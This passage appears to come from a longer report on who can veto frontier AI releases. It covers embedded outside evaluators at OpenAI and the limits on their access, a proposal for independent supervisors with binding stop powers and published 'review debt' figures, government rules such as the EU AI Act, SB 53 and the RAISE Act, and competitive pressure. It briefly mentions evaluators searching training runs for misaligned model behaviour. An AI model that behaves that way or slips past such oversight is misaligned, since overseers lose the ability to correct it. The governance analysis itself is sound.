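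When a Google DeepMind model reaches an alert threshold, groups such as the AGI Safety Council review and approve the response plan, according to the company policy quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025). These groups are part of the company, and approving a response plan is not the same as approving a release.

### Outside assessors with desks but no veto

On 12 September 2026, Altman promised to match Anthropic's pledge to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI signed its first four agreements on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reviewed the terms and concluded they fell well short of the promise.

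Apollo Research will place a team of six at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower task than it had proposed. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. The assessors have no access to OpenAI's Slack, and the company limits whom they can talk to.

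Some of the terms limit OpenAI's control over what Apollo publishes. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it can't request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish something it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo confirms it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose that it declined.

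None of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own commitments, so they would probably not discover that an executive had bypassed a review. A second Transluce project, planned for early 2027, would come closer to doing this, because Transluce would learn how test results affect release decisions.

Assessors can still make a veto stronger by giving the safety team and the board evidence that doesn't come from the people who want to launch. But nobody has to wait for their reports, and none of the four can stop a release.

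A developer can capture an assessor even when good people do the assessing. thezvi relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire refused. Goodfire deserves credit for refusing, but an assessor that a developer might buy, hire or drop has reasons to soften its criticism.

### A supervisor who could say no

*Who Can Say No?* proposes turning such assessors into supervisors. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept Anthropic's comparison with bank supervision but argue that its plan leaves out what makes bank supervision work. A bank can't stop paying a supervisor it disagrees with. The supervisor can also escalate from questions to warnings to orders, and finally to actions such as freezing a product.

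In one proposal, the AI supervisor would be a team inside each developer with employee-level access. All participating developers would pay into a fund administered by an independent body. A concern would go first to a named senior person, then to the company's board, then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. The team could stop only actions on a short published list: starting a training run above a set amount of computing, releasing a model above a set capability, or letting agents work outside a sandbox. The person who holds this power would not report to the chief executive, and the chief executive could not dismiss them.

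This is the only proposal here that gives an outsider placed inside the company a binding veto over a release. Its greatest weakness is that it would start as a contract, because the independent body doesn't exist and no law requires one. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a developer facing an expensive stop could withdraw from the contract or move the work to another country, and that lasting oversight would need legislation.

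The power to stop a release does little good if the supervisor never uses it. Swiss regulators had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had been concerned about the bank for years, but they never used their strongest powers before it collapsed in 2023. A supervisor would also depend on the developer for information, and many people able to do the job have worked for a developer or will want to.

The paper's other main proposal is to publish two numbers for each new model: how long it took to build, and how long an independent team took to complete a review that the team had defined beforehand. Suppose a developer builds a new model every 10 weeks and one team needs 12 weeks to review each. The first review ends 12 weeks after the model is ready. The team then falls two weeks further behind with every model, so the sixth review ends 22 weeks after the sixth model is ready, and by then the developer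 has finished two more. Adding staff could shorten the reviews, but without the two numbers nobody outside would know that the reviews were falling behind.

Rosenbacke and colleagues call the unfinished work "review debt". They don't claim that checking must be faster than building, and they warn that a review's length doesn't determine its quality. Each developer would also publish in advance what reviewers must finish before the next step can begin. The July attack shows why timing matters. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May, but nobody understood its significance until an audit two months later.

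The evidence for these measures is mainly analogy. The paper lists 50 older mechanisms, from football referees to quarantine, and acknowledges that none of the governance theories it discusses shows that the measures would work. Three of its four authors disclose that they also work on tools for this kind of decision review. But the first step they propose is modest. A developer could publish who can stop a release, who can override them and how long its last review took, without slowing down or revealing how its models work.

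### What governments require, and what they can stop

Most of the recent rules require developers to disclose information or allow inspections. Only the European one gives officials a clear power to take a model off the market.

| Arrangement | What the developer does | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September 2026 | Accepts independent assessment of its safety controls, voluntarily | None |
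| US executive order, June 2026 | Offers certain models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, voluntarily | None formally |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Assesses severe risks and reports on its models to the EU's AI Office | The European Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |
| California's SB 53 | Publishes and follows its own framework, reports serious incidents | None in advance; fines of up to $1 million per violation |
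| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publishes its safety framework, reports incidents within 72 hours | None in advance; fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois's audit law | Undergoes outside audits | An audit finding stops nothing by itself |

The American government has more influence over model releases than its formal powers suggest. The June order is voluntary, but OpenAI staggered the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave it details of the chosen partners. OpenAI warned that this level of government access should not become permanent, according to CNA's *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* calls the reviews "nominally voluntary". Developers can't know in advance what would satisfy the government, nor can safety teams rely on it to object for the right reasons.

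Developers that sign the EU code promise to go ahead only if they themselves judge the risk acceptable, so the promise gives no outsider a veto. The Commission's power comes from the AI Act, which underlies the code, and it could not enforce the relevant duties before August 2026. It must find serious grounds for concern before demanding that a company restrict or withdraw a model. Withdrawal would do little about weights that people had already downloaded.

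The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have gone further by prohibiting developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor brought the law close to California's, which emphasizes disclosure.

Disclosure can still help keep a veto in force. SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it can't quietly weaken a threshold. The law also protects employees who assess catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel, which a safety reviewer could use if an objection disappeared. The Illinois audits could show whether a company follows its written procedure, including whether three people signed.

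Courts can also stop a developer, but usually only after the harm. California's suit against OpenAI asks for penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If each of the roughly 80 reported incidents counted as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI organisations, the total would be only $400,000. An injunction would matter far more. Florida's attorney general has asked for an emergency order to halt ChatGPT's development until third parties approve its safeguards. thezvi doesn't know whether the case has merit, and some commentators doubt it is compatible with the First Amendment.

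### Competitive loss

Any of these designs could delay one company's launch while its rivals carry on. OpenAI has said its pause in training and evaluation put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it made such choices without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards (InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026)). Anthropic, which had earlier confirmed a delay to pretraining, said the delay was six weeks and that it had made the decision independently of any safety incidents.

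Some of these designs are less of a burden than they may seem. Naming the person who overrides a refusal doesn't delay a release, and neither does appointing deputies. Starting the safety review in March instead of June might even save time. Rosenbacke and colleagues go further and argue that customers will prefer a developer that can show who checked its model, so the first developer to offer this will sell more. They admit that this depends on buyers asking who checked the model, and they offer no sales figures.

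The first company to accept binding stops on training and release may lose business to one that doesn't. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that such stops take effect only after a set number of developers have signed, as many treaties do. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi, which might give them somewhere to agree on the terms.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have proposed shared standards under which a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever its models were about to pass a set level of capability. They left open how to enforce them. They favour basing the levels on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between developers and misses gains from step-by-step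 reasoning. OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, and outsiders can't verify them.
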